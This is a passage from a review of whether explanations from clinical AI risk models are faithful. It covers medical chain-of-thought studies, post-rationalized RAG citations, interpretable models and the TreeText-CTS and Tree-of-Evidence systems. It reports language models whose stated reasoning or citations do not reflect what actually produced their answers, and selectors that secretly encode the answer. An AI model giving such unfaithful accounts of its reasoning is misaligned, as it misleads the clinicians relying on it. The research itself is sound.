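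In 72.9% of such cases, across the 11 models whose reasoning could be examined, the text did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually reasonable, and leaving the edit out of the explanation was sometimes reasonable too. For example, if a patient's age makes no difference to the choice of drug, an explanation could reasonably omit it even if the model took it into account.

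The reasoning mentioned the edit in 10.5% of cases. In about 17%, the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit. These cases are harder to excuse, though some of the changes may be noise, since the models' answers changed about as often after harmless edits as after clinically important ones.

Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning, by cutting it short or deleting and altering steps, and had the models continue. Accuracy barely changed. The models could have worked out the answer again from the original question, but asking nine of them to answer without any written reasoning also made little difference, with a median gain of 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not cause the answer. They note that this is a weaker charge than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did cause the answer. Most of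 the models they tested are small or several generations old.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) found a larger effect in two medical models that take both images and text. When the researchers altered a clinical detail in the stated reasoning, 32.5% of previously correct answers changed in one model and 46.0% in the other. The altered text had more influence when the model had to continue from it as its own reasoning than when it appeared in a new prompt, by 39.8 percentage points in one model and 4.9 in the other. So the written reasoning of some models does affect their answers, but results from different tests are hard to compare.

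None of these experiments had a model estimate a patient's risk from a long record. Exam questions are short and nearly every detail is deliberate, so the rates could be quite different on a hospital ward.

### Citations and the passages behind them

A citation seems safer than reasoning without sources because the reader can open the source. Language models that cite sources often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question.

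Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally influenced the statement. These conditions correspond to location, support and use. If a system writes an answer and only then searches for something to cite, they call the citation unfaithful by design, because the search played no part in producing the answer. A model that writes the answer and citations together might cite faithfully but is not guaranteed to.

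Researchers tested for what they call post-rationalization, where a model already has an answer and attaches whichever passage seems to fit. They gave general-knowledge questions to Command R+, a model built for RAG. After the model had answered, they copied a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for the same statement. It did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

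Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model and added a control that the first study lacked. They asked how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage with the planted words) − P(cites it without them)

The control, which uses the same input without the planted words, matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. If researchers count any citation of such a passage, the control rate is 100%, because they selected passages that were already cited. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, the rate with planting was between 79% and 90%, which would look alarming without the control. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, because the model gives its original answer again when it receives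 the original input. Planting raised the citation rate for these passages by 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percentage points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and by 2.9 points on a fourth based on other web pages.

These figures are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, and the earlier one counted only cases where the planted words reappeared in the new answer. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. After the researchers add four words of that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cites the summary instead, although the article is still available.

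Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable explanation. The planted words are in the altered passage, and the model was instructed to answer from the passages, so citing it could count as following instructions. They did not check examples by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They also found that training models to answer correctly does not fix the problem. Of three models trained this way, none cited significantly more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

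Copied notes in a hospital record repeat the same words, so a model that chooses citations by matching words could cite any of the copies. An exact quotation would prove that the words are in the cited note, but not that the answer depended on that note.

A more direct test, which neither study ran, would alter the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if the relevant information in a faithfully cited source changes, the model should either change its statement or rely on something else. For the invented patient, a tester could replace the lactate of 2.6 with 1.2 and see whether a sentence about rising lactate disappears.

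### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people should avoid this problem rather than try to solve it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced afterwards must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the original model, it would be equivalent to that model, and people could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which group a particular patient belongs to.

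Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful, structured variables, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones, contrary to the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. Developers should therefore have to try an interpretable model before anyone accepts a black box for a serious decision. NEURON falls short of that standard because Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared four types of model that are hard to interpret but no simple one, such as a points score or logistic regression, so nobody can tell how much accuracy the extra complexity added.

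Researchers can test post-hoc explanations to identify and reject bad ones, but these tests usually report averages over many patients, while Rudin worries about the individual patient whose explanation is wrong. One test removes the inputs that SHAP ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. Another compares the evidence SHAP selects with evidence found by direct search. Such tests have exposed faults, including the ones described above.

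Another reply is that an explanation can be very close to the model. For models made of decision trees, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP can calculate the values exactly instead of estimating them from samples. LIME only has to match the predictor near one patient, so it could be accurate there even if it is not accurate everywhere. This answers part of Rudin's argument, because an explanation of a single prediction does not have to replace the whole model. But even an exact explanation can leave out detail. In the MAP and lactate example, the values of 11 and 9 points were exact for both predictors, yet they did not show how differently the two would respond to a change in blood pressure.

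A hospital cannot rebuild some models, such as a purchased risk score whose workings belong to the supplier or a commercial language model that it can reach only over the internet. Rudin would tell the hospital not to buy such a product for serious decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. That is good advice for a risk based on a few dozen measurements, and putting SHAP values into prose is a poor substitute for following it. But for a model that has to process thousands of words of clinical notes, an equally accurate interpretable alternative may not exist. The hospital can still change an input, such as replacing the pressure reading of 64 with 70, and record how the risk changes. This test is limited, but it runs the actual model on the patient's data and doesn't need a language model to describe the result.

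## Can everything the model reads be built from the record by fixed rules?

If a predictor receives only statements that software has produced from the record by fixed rules, the reasons shown on screen are its actual input. An auditor doesn't have to reconstruct that input and can rerun the rules that produced it. Lee and colleagues designed TreeText-CTS (CTS stands for clinical time series) this way. Decision trees supply the rules, and a language model computes the risk from the resulting text.

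### From measurements to a statement

The software first divides the patient's stay into windows of seven lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 hours. A short window can catch a sudden drop in blood pressure, and a long one can catch a problem that lasts all day. In each window the software calculates nine statistics for every variable. The 2012 mortality data have 37 variables that change over time, which makes 333 numbers per window. For the invented patient's eight hours, eight of the nine statistics are:

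| Statistic | Heart rate | MAP | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 118 | 66 | 2.6 |
| Mean | 111.3 | 67 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 104 | 64 | 1.8 |
| Maximum | 118 | 71 | 2.6 |
| Count | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Net change | +14 | −5 | +0.8 |
| Missing (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ninth is the time since the last reading, which needs exact clock times that the example doesn't give.

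A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers like these. Each answer determines the next question, until the patient reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a score. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues use XGBoost, a popular boosting program, to train a separate model for each window length, with at most 30 trees per model and five questions on any path. Each training window is labeled with the patient's eventual outcome, so an uneventful hour on the first day is labeled a death if the patient died later. They freeze the trees after training.

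A new patient ends up at one leaf in every tree, and the conditions on the way to that leaf form a path. The paper's main example is a path from the sepsis data, and the invented patient happens to satisfy all of it:

| Condition in the tree | Patient's value | Text |
|---|---|---|
| MAP_min <= 65 | 64 | minimum MAP is at most 65 |
| HR_last > 110 | 118 | last HR is higher than 110 |
| Lactate_max > 2.0 | 2.6 | maximum lactate is higher than 2.0 |

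A template turns each inequality into words and puts the window, "From 16:00 to 24:00", in front, without using a language model. The software also removes redundant conditions from the path. If the path contains both "SBP > 40" and "SBP > 50" (SBP is systolic blood pressure), the software keeps only "SBP > 50". It also drops conditions that only restate the possible range of a variable.

The software stores four numbers with the text: the end of the window (24 hours), its length (8 hours), the tree (7) and the leaf (26). These are enough to find the original path and, with the variable names, the readings behind it. In the earlier notation, the window and the variable identify *O*, the statistic is *g*, and the threshold and template are *r*.

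A clinician could easily miss that the text gives the threshold but not the patient's value, and that the language model never receives that value. A patient whose lowest MAP was 35 would get the same sentence as one whose lowest was 64, if both reached this leaf.

The printed text also has no units, so a reader can't tell which unit a lactate value is in. *Benchmark time series data sets for PyTorch* (2022), which documents the 2012 data, lists lactate in mmol/L, but *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020), an analysis of the sepsis competition, lists it in mg/dL. A lactate of 2.0 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, while 2.0 mg/dL would be extraordinarily low. The threshold makes clinical sense only in mmol/L, so the mg/dL in the 2020 paper is probably a mistake.

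### From several hundred statements to a risk

Before the system processes any new patient, a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, receives each leaf's conditions, a description of the task and a glossary of the variables. It decides whether the conditions together have a recognisable clinical meaning. If so, it writes a clinical gloss of up to 30 words, which the software appends to the statement. The gloss for the path above is "compatible with hypotension, tachycardia, and elevated lactate", meaning low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and raised lactate. Lee and colleagues store the glosses and reuse them for every patient who reaches the same leaf.

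The trees produce far more statements than anyone would want to read, so the software cuts the number down in two stages. It begins by scoring each leaf:

score = log(1 + *n*) · | *p* − *p*₀ |

where *n* is the number of training windows that reached the leaf, *p* is the share of them with the outcome, and *p*₀ is the share in the whole training set. Suppose 14.25% of patients die, as in the 2012 training data. A leaf with 400 windows and a death rate of 40% scores 1.54 (using natural logarithms), and a leaf with 20 windows and a rate of 60% scores 1.39, so the larger leaf ranks higher despite its less extreme rate. Leaves with unusually low death rates can score well too, which lets reassuring evidence through. The software keeps the five best leaves in each window.

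A small neural network then selects from the remaining statements. For each one, it receives a numerical representation of the text and eight other numbers, such as how recent and how long the window is and whether the statement has a gloss. It keeps the statements it scores above zero, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 30.

Nobody can label the right selection in advance, so the selector learns by trial. During training, it makes one selection by its current rule and another partly at random, and the language model computes a risk from each. Suppose the patient died, and the rule's selection gives a risk of 50% while the partly random one gives 60%. The usual penalty is −log(risk), which is 0.69 for the first and 0.51 for the second. If this improvement of 0.18 is larger than the average for that batch of patients, the selector becomes more likely to repeat the choices in the partly random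 selection.

Finally, the software joins the patient's age, sex and other fixed details to the selected statements, in order of time, and passes the text to BioClinical ModernBERT. This is an encoder, a language model that converts text into a list of numbers and writes nothing itself. The predicted risk is

risk = σ( *w* · *f*(text) + *b* )

where *f*(text) is the encoder's list of numbers, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The selector and encoder learn together, while the trees, templates and glosses stay fixed.

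### How accurate it is

Lee and colleagues tested the system on the 2012 mortality data (11,986 patients after exclusions), on hospital deaths in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records (21,057), and on the 2019 sepsis data (38,800). The sepsis task is easier to run than the original competition because it requires one prediction per patient, from up to 60 hours of data, instead of one every hour.

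The experiments compared TreeText-CTS with four other ways of giving a language model the record. WRDP writes out every variable hour by hour. Decode lists the readings in six-hour blocks. Record2Vec and TimeCP have a language model write about the patient first. Each method was tested both with a predictor like its original one and with the same encoder as TreeText-CTS, to separate the effect of the text from that of the predictor. The table gives AUROC and then AUPRC, averaged over three training runs, with the best competitor for each score.

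| Method | Mortality 2012 | MIMIC-III | Sepsis 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeText-CTS | 0.857 / 0.524 | 0.858 / 0.501 | 0.907 / 0.476 |
| Best other text method | 0.824 / 0.464 | 0.839 / 0.429 | 0.885 / 0.379 |
| Best numerical model | 0.870 / 0.554 | 0.854 / 0.501 | 0.917 / 0.464 |

TreeText-CTS leads the other text methods by a large margin, 6 to 10 points of AUPRC, on all three data sets. Its results against the eight numerical models are closer. It is behind on the 2012 data, level on AUPRC for MIMIC-III, and ahead by about 1 point of AUPRC on sepsis. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation between its own training runs, which was 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues claim only that it is competitive with numerical models, and their results support that.

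### Which parts produce the accuracy

They also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. These are the AUPRC values:

| Version | Mortality 2012 | MIMIC-III | Sepsis 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.476 |
| No clinical glosses | 0.483 | 0.462 | 0.466 |
| Leaf score chooses the statements | 0.492 | 0.440 | 0.350 |
| Leaf numbers instead of text | 0.507 | 0.490 | 0.408 |
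| Encoder with no prior training | 0.505 | 0.488 | 0.409 |
| Trees alone | 0.481 | 0.407 | 0.252 |

For the version with leaf numbers, Lee and colleagues kept the full system's selection of statements but replaced each one with a code for its window, tree and leaf. A small neural network computed the risk from these codes. No clinician could read this input, but the version scored within 2 points of the full system on the two mortality tasks, and its AUROC on MIMIC-III was slightly higher (0.860 against 0.858). An encoder that received the text but started with random weights, and so had no earlier training on English or medical text, did about as well as the version with codes.

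On those two tasks, then, the words add little to what the predictor gets from knowing which leaves the patient reached. Without the glosses, the text does worse than the codes, with an AUPRC of 0.483 against 0.507 on the 2012 data and 0.462 against 0.490 on MIMIC-III. But on sepsis, the text beats the codes by almost 7 points, and most of that advantage remains without the glosses. The paper does not explain why sepsis differs.

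Lee and colleagues write that removing the glosses reduces performance less than removing the trained selector. That is true for AUROC throughout, but not for AUPRC on the 2012 data, which falls 4.1 points without the glosses and 3.2 without the selector.

The trees-alone version is a weak baseline. It takes the risks that XGBoost gives for all the windows of a stay and uses either their average or their maximum, whichever performs better in the table. A quiet hour on the first day therefore lowers the average, and a single odd hour can determine the maximum. A fairer test would train one tree model on the statistics from all window lengths together, but the paper doesn't include one. We therefore can't yet tell how much accuracy the language model adds to a good tree model, which Rudin would want to know before accepting the more complicated system.

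A hospital might also prefer to show fewer statements. On the 2012 data, the selector's top 5 statements gave an AUPRC of 0.469, slightly above the best competing text method. AUPRC rose to 0.498 with 15 statements and 0.524 with 30, then fell to 0.509 with 35. Thirty statements with up to five conditions each is a lot to check during a ward round. Five would be much more practical, though AUPRC would be about 5 points lower than with 30.

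The selector favours long windows. In the 2012 data, the share of 48-hour windows is about seven times as high in the final selection as among the candidates, while the share of one-hour windows is only a quarter as high. Long windows make the evidence harder to check by hand, because a two-day mean depends on every reading in those two days.

### What the design guarantees

Lee and colleagues list five properties that hold for every prediction because of how they built the system:

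- Every selected statement keeps its window, tree and leaf.
- Every selected statement contains the text that the template produced.
- The stored numbers lead back to the full original path, including conditions that the tidying removed.
- A gloss appears only if the language model marked the leaf as clinically meaningful.
- No language model writes free text about an individual patient.

The first three cover location and recomputation. Anyone with the patient's data, the trees and the templates can reproduce the statements. The fifth rules out the made-up lactate values that a written summary can contain, because the language model that writes the glosses never receives a patient's data.

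According to the paper, these properties do not make the evidence clinically correct, causal or fair, or the risk well calibrated. Glosses may be incomplete or unsupported. The selector cannot choose a pattern that is missing from the nine statistics, the trees or the pre-selected leaves. All the tests used past data from public intensive-care collections, so they don't show that the system is ready for use on a ward.

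### Glosses are part of the input

The abstract describes every span of the encoder's input as "constructed from activated tree-path threshold conditions". This is only loosely true of the glosses, which the language model wrote after reading the conditions, with no fixed rule connecting the two. Lee and colleagues call the glosses auxiliary and treat the template text as the part an auditor can rely on. But the encoder receives both as one string, and removing the glosses lowers AUPRC by about 4 points on each mortality task. The prediction therefore depends partly on text that a language model wrote and that nobody can derive from the record. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the paper's figures.

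The language model wrote a gloss for 44% of the 16,372 leaves across the three data sets. The paper's main case study is of a patient who died and whose predicted risk was 83%. In that case, 22 of the 30 selected statements had a gloss.

Some of the glosses go beyond what the conditions support. A second case, which Lee and colleagues label P12-B, is a 42-year-old man in a surgical intensive care unit who survived. One of the statements about him includes the condition that his last recorded weight is at most 131.8 kg, and the gloss describes a "lower-weight patient". A man of 130 kg would get the same description. Instructing the language model not to add unsupported facts evidently did not prevent this.

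These errors are easier to deal with than errors in a patient summary. Each gloss belongs to a leaf, so a mistake in it is the same for every patient who reaches that leaf, and someone can find and correct it before the system is used. The 2012 data have 2,349 glosses, which two clinicians could review in a few weeks, although Lee and colleagues report no such review.

Leaving the glosses out is simpler still. The version without them has a higher AUPRC than every competing text method on all three data sets (0.483 against 0.464 on the 2012 data, for example). A hospital that wanted every clinical statement in the input to come from a fixed rule could use this version, but would lose between 1 and 4 points.

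The trace ends at the encoder's input, with or without glosses. An auditor can establish which 30 statements went in and how software produced them, but cannot determine from the stored numbers how much each statement contributed to a predicted risk of 83%.

### Statements about tests that nobody did

The more serious problem comes from how the software handles windows that contain no reading of a variable, which are common. According to the paper's appendix, the software sets the count and the net change to 0, the missingness indicator to 1, and the time since the last reading to the length of the window. It sets the last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum to −1.

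Silva and colleagues follow convention in using −1 for missing or unknown data in the 2012 competition files, where valid values are never negative. But when a template turns a comparison with −1 into English, it can state that "minimum MAP is at most 65" for a patient whose pressure nobody measured, because −1 is below 65. Lee and colleagues do not mention this consequence, but it follows from their settings.

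A "higher than" condition with a threshold of zero or more can be met only if a value was recorded, because an empty window is coded as −1. For the invented patient, "last HR is higher than 110" therefore means that somebody recorded a heart rate. An empty window can also meet an "at most" condition, unless another condition on the same path excludes it. For example, "mean urine output is at most 46.7" shows that urine output was recorded if the path also requires the mean to be above 17.5.

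The paper's main example has no such protection for MAP. If the three pressure readings were missing from the invented patient's record but the heart rate and lactate stayed the same, the patient would still satisfy every printed condition, and the encoder would still receive the words "compatible with hypotension".

Empty windows are common in these data. *T1* (2026), a paper on filling gaps in time series, reports that 19% of heart-rate values are missing in the 2012 data, and that the missing rates for laboratory tests range from 51% to 100%. *Temporal Dynamic Embedding for Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (2025) reports that 97.3% of lactate values are missing in the sepsis data. In a one-hour window, a condition that lactate is at or below some threshold will usually be true because nobody ordered the test.

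This happens in case P12-B. The paper prints 10 of his 30 selected statements. One of them, covering 11:00 to 43:00 (hours from admission), includes the condition that his minimum troponin-I (the test for heart damage) is at most 4.6 µg/L. But WRDP's hour-by-hour text gives his troponin-I as 8.29 in every hour that the paper prints. If 8.29 were the only real reading from that window, the minimum would be 8.29 and the condition would be false.

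The most likely explanation is that nobody measured troponin between 11:00 and 43:00, so the software compared −1 with 4.6. Fewer than 1 in 20 patients in this data set ever had the test. But the paper shows only the first 12 hourly values, so there may have been a lower reading later in the stay.

His blood pressure leaves much less room for doubt. The data contain two kinds of MAP: one from a line in an artery and one from a cuff, labelled NIMAP for non-invasive. Another selected statement, for 09:00 to 15:00, includes "NIMAP max is at most 75". The paper also prints his values every six hours, with the latest reading carried forward until a new one replaces it:

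| Variable | 6:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 | 24:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIMAP (cuff) | 128.3 | 128.3 | 128.3 | 128.3 |
| MAP (arterial line) | 97 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The cuff value stays at exactly 128.3 until 36:00, almost certainly because nobody used the cuff again until after that time. So the window from 09:00 to 15:00 contains no cuff reading, and the statement is true only because of the −1. The encoder received text that puts the highest cuff pressure at 75 or lower, although the last cuff reading was 128.3 and the arterial line showed about 99.

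For the overlapping window from 07:00 to 15:00, the selected evidence includes "NIMAP mean is at most 100", although again nobody took a reading. Here the gloss adds a clinical finding, "non-elevated non-invasive mean arterial pressure".

The 10 printed statements for P12-B contain 17 "at most" conditions. A window with no readings would satisfy 13 of them without failing any other printed condition on the same variable. One statement requires only that blood urea nitrogen is at most 28 and platelets at most 366, so it would be true of a patient who had no blood tests in the 32-hour window. P12-B did have these tests, and most of the 13 conditions probably rest on real readings, but the reader cannot tell which ones do.

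The same doubt applies to the case study of the patient who died. One of the selector's three highest-scored statements includes the condition that the mean respiratory rate is at most 10 breaths per minute, and its gloss describes a "markedly reduced respiratory rate". No other printed condition requires a respiratory rate to have been recorded. The paper doesn't give the readings, so this patient may have been breathing very slowly or may have had no rate recorded in those two hours.

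The tidying step could make this problem worse by removing conditions that show whether a value was measured. For example, a tree can separate measured from unmeasured values of the Glasgow Coma Score (GCS), which runs from 3 to 15, with the condition "GCS minimum is at least 3". Every real score meets this condition and −1, the marker for an unmeasured score, fails it, so the condition means "somebody assessed the patient". The tidying rule could remove it because it appears only to restate the score's possible range. An auditor could recover the condition from the stored path, but neither the clinician nor the encoder would receive it.

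The sentence passes the recomputation check because the software will compare −1 with 75 and produce the same wording every time. The location check leads to a window with no entries. The sentence fails the support check because no reader of the record would agree that the highest cuff pressure was 75 or lower.

A template could fix this without a language model. The software already stores the number of readings in each window, so the template could write "NIMAP not measured" whenever the count is zero. The system would need some redesign, because it stores one text per leaf and reuses it for all patients, whereas the corrected text would depend on the patient. The encoder would also need retraining on the new wording. The text should still include missing measurements, since the absence of a test can help predict the outcome, but it should describe them as missing.

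Two of the ten windows printed in P12-B's evidence, one of six hours (09:00 to 15:00) and one of seven, don't match any window length the system uses. The software may have shortened them for a reason the paper doesn't give. An auditor would also need to know the rule for shortening windows to rebuild the statements.

### The same patient as a list and as a summary

Lee and colleagues print P12-B's stay in several forms, so readers can compare the statements with the two main alternatives, which are writing out the readings and having a language model summarise them.

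| Text given to the language model | Length | What a reader can trace | A test that nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-path statements | 1,668 word pieces | Each statement to a window, tree and leaf | Can make an "at most" condition true |
| Readings in six-hour blocks (Decode) | 2,689 characters | Each value to a block | Does not appear |
| Every variable, hour by hour (WRDP) | 13,057 characters | Each value to an hour | Can appear as a number in every hour |
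| Written summary (TimeCP) | 992 characters | Nothing directly | Depends on the summary |

The hour-by-hour text is the easiest to criticise because it repeats the patient's weight, 83.48 kg, and his troponin, 8.29, for hour after hour, as if somebody had measured them each time. The troponin value may not be his. The carried-forward table starts with an ALT (a liver enzyme) of 360.38 at admission, but the six-hour blocks give his first result as 17. The 360.38 is probably an average over other patients, used until the first real reading. If the same is true of the 8.29, the record contains no troponin result, yet one method gives the language model a minimum of at most 4.6 and the other gives it 8.29 throughout.

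The six-hour blocks are much closer to the record. Despite the paper's emphasis on compact evidence, thirty tree-path statements would be more than twice as long as the blocks, at roughly 5,900 characters judging by the ten the paper prints. The blocks still involve some calculation. Monitors don't display a heart rate of 109.25, so it must be an average of several readings, and a trace would have to lead to all of them.

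The TimeCP summary is the shortest and most pleasant to read. It describes "severe hypertension" with systolic peaks above 200 mmHg, fast breathing that gets progressively worse, and a "high-risk clinical course". But the highest systolic pressure in the printed data is 175, and the respiratory rate rises from 15 to 21 by 18:00, then stays at about 20. Some readings between the printed times may have been higher, but the summary includes no times or sources to help a clinician find them. Lee and colleagues themselves mark several of its phrases as unsupported by the printed data or stronger than the measurements justify.

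The summary also correctly states that the oxygen level in his arterial blood fell from 198 to 72 mmHg. A clinician would want to know this, but none of the printed tree-path statements includes it. A tree could have used the fall, because net change is one of the nine statistics, but the resulting statement would have given a threshold rather than the two values.

The six-hour blocks are the best of the four for checking a single fact, such as whether P12-B's blood pressure was low on the first day. They give an arterial pressure of 99.17 at 12:00, while two tree-path statements suggest a lower pressure without any reading to support it. But Decode's best AUPRC on the 2012 data was 0.438, compared with 0.524 for TreeText-CTS. A screen could show the statements, which are the model's actual input, with the readings from the same window beside each one. A clinician would then see at once that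 there was no cuff reading.

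## Can it be guaranteed that the prediction used the evidence shown?

Three kinds of design restrict how evidence can reach the prediction, so knowing how a system is built partly establishes whether its prediction used the evidence shown. TreeText-CTS guarantees which statements the predictor receives, but not how much each one affects the prediction.

| Design | How it computes the risk | Guaranteed by construction | Not guaranteed |
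|---|---|---|---|
| Select-then-predict | A selector picks evidence units, and the predictor receives only those | The contents of the other units never reach the predictor | That the values in the selected units mattered |
| Additive model | Each unit gets its own score, and the software adds the scores up | Each unit's exact share of the total | That the unit is true |
| Concept bottleneck | One model scores named concepts, and a second computes the risk from those scores | The input affects the risk only through the scores | That a score contains only what its name says |

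### How a selector can give away the answer

In a select-then-predict model, a lactate result that the selector leaves out cannot directly influence the predictor. But the selector may have had the whole record as input, so its choice of evidence can convey information that the evidence itself does not contain.

Suppose a selector may pass on only one measurement, either the latest heart rate or the latest lactate, and developers train it together with the predictor. The two could settle on a code in which the selector picks heart rate for patients who are likely to die and lactate for everybody else:

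| Patient | Rest of the record | Evidence shown | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deep coma, failing kidneys | Heart rate 82 | 90% |
| B | Septic shock | Heart rate 118 | 90% |
| C | Routine recovery from surgery | Lactate 1.1 | 5% |
| D | Brief seizure, now well | Lactate 4.0 | 5% |

The predictor needs only to identify which measurement it received. It ignores the value, so a normal heart rate of 82 comes with a risk of 90%. For patient B, the evidence even looks convincing. An auditor could expose the code by changing 82 to 60 while keeping the same measurement selected, because the risk would stay at 90%.

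Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that models trained in this way do develop such codes. One of them, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. To test whether the pixels contained that much information, the researchers trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The selector had no part in this training, so the evaluator could not learn its code. When EVAL-X was given the pixels L2X had chosen, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

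A selector can also show relevant evidence while omitting other evidence it used. In another example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts death in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, imaging of the heart is informative, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the right image, then show the clinician that image without the troponin result.

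Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both cases. Let *v* be the selected units, *a* their values and *y* the outcome. The selection encodes the answer if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(*y* | *v* has values *a*, and the selector chose *v*) ≠ P(*y* | *v* has values *a*)

Suppose 8% of all patients with a heart rate of 82 die, but 90% die among those for whom the selector chose to show that heart rate. Both groups have the same heart rate, so the difference comes from the selector's choice.

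### Remedies for encoding

Jethani and colleagues propose training the predictor on random selections, as they did with the evaluator, so that it has no code to learn. Their method, REAL-X, reached 93.8% accuracy on the digits, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked its selections against those of three other methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57.

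This does not solve the troponin problem. Puli and colleagues built images in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the correct label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the animal picture that determined the label and never the colour patch.

EVAL-X can also miss encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way of choosing words from film reviews that uses the model's predicted answer but no other information about how the model works. Ten words chosen this way gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to pass as a genuine explanation.

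Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · *I*(selection; outcome | values)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and α sets the size of the penalty. The researchers used the score to test Llama 3, a language model, on short reviews that described a day and a film with one adjective each. In some reviews, the second sentence was an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the film's sentiment and for every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one did.

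A simpler safeguard is to limit what the selector can respond to. If a screen always shows the same ten measurements, the choice of measurements cannot carry information about the patient. The TreeText-CTS selector is trained together with its encoder, which is risky, but it scores each statement separately, so its choices are less able to convey information about the rest of the record.

### Tree-of-Evidence

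*Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) applies evidence selection to records that combine measurements and text. In the main test, the software predicts death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care, using 74,829 stays from the MIMIC-IV database. An evidence unit is either one hour of measurements or a passage of about three sentences from a radiology report. The hourly unit is coarse because it summarizes all the vital signs and laboratory values from that hour. One predictor takes the hourly units and another takes the passages, and the software adds their outputs to get the risk.

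The software then looks for a small set of units that reproduces this risk:

1. It computes the risk from all the data and notes whether the model predicts death or survival.
2. Starting from an empty set, it tries adding each available unit, up to 24 hours and 20 passages.
3. It scores the resulting sets and keeps the best eight. Keeping several candidates instead of one makes this a beam search.
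4. It extends each of the eight by one more unit, scores the new sets, and repeats. It stops when the best set meets two thresholds, or after ten steps.

The score of a set *m* is

score(*m*) = *C*(*m*) + λ*S*(*m*) − μ*K*(*m*)

*C* is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it has only the units in *m*. *S* is 1 minus the gap between the risk from *m* and the risk from all the data. *K* is the number of units. Nnamdi and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05. If the full data give an 80% risk of death, three possible sets of one unit would score as follows:

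| Risk from the unit alone | *C* | *S* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.75 |

The unit that matches the model's risk exactly scores no better than the one that exaggerates it by 15 points. With λ at 1, overshooting raises *C* and lowers *S* by the same amount, so the score penalises sets that understate the prediction but not sets that overstate it. Nnamdi and colleagues say that *S* makes the search match the full model's calibration. It does help, since the average error doubles without it, but λ would have to be above 1 to favour an exact match.

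### Enough evidence, but not necessary evidence

Two standard tests measure how closely selected evidence is tied to a prediction. Sufficiency tests whether the evidence alone reproduces the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much removing only that evidence changes the prediction.

On sufficiency, Tree-of-Evidence does well. The model's AUROC is 0.806 with all the data and 0.800 with five units. The risk from five units differs from the full-data risk by 0.040 on average, or 4 percentage points. (That compares the model with itself. Against actual outcomes, the probabilities are poor with or without the selection, with an average gap of about 25 points.) SHAP, which the researchers used to rank the same units, does equally well from five units upward:

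| Units | Tree-of-Evidence: AUROC / average error | SHAP: AUROC / average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.783 / 0.096 | 0.764 / 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.800 / 0.040 | 0.801 / 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.803 / 0.035 | 0.802 / 0.024 |

The search therefore has a clear advantage only when a clinician wants to see very little evidence.

The comprehensiveness results are much weaker. Removing the five selected units lowers the probability of the original prediction by only 0.111 on average, and even removing 24 selected units lowers it by only 0.161.

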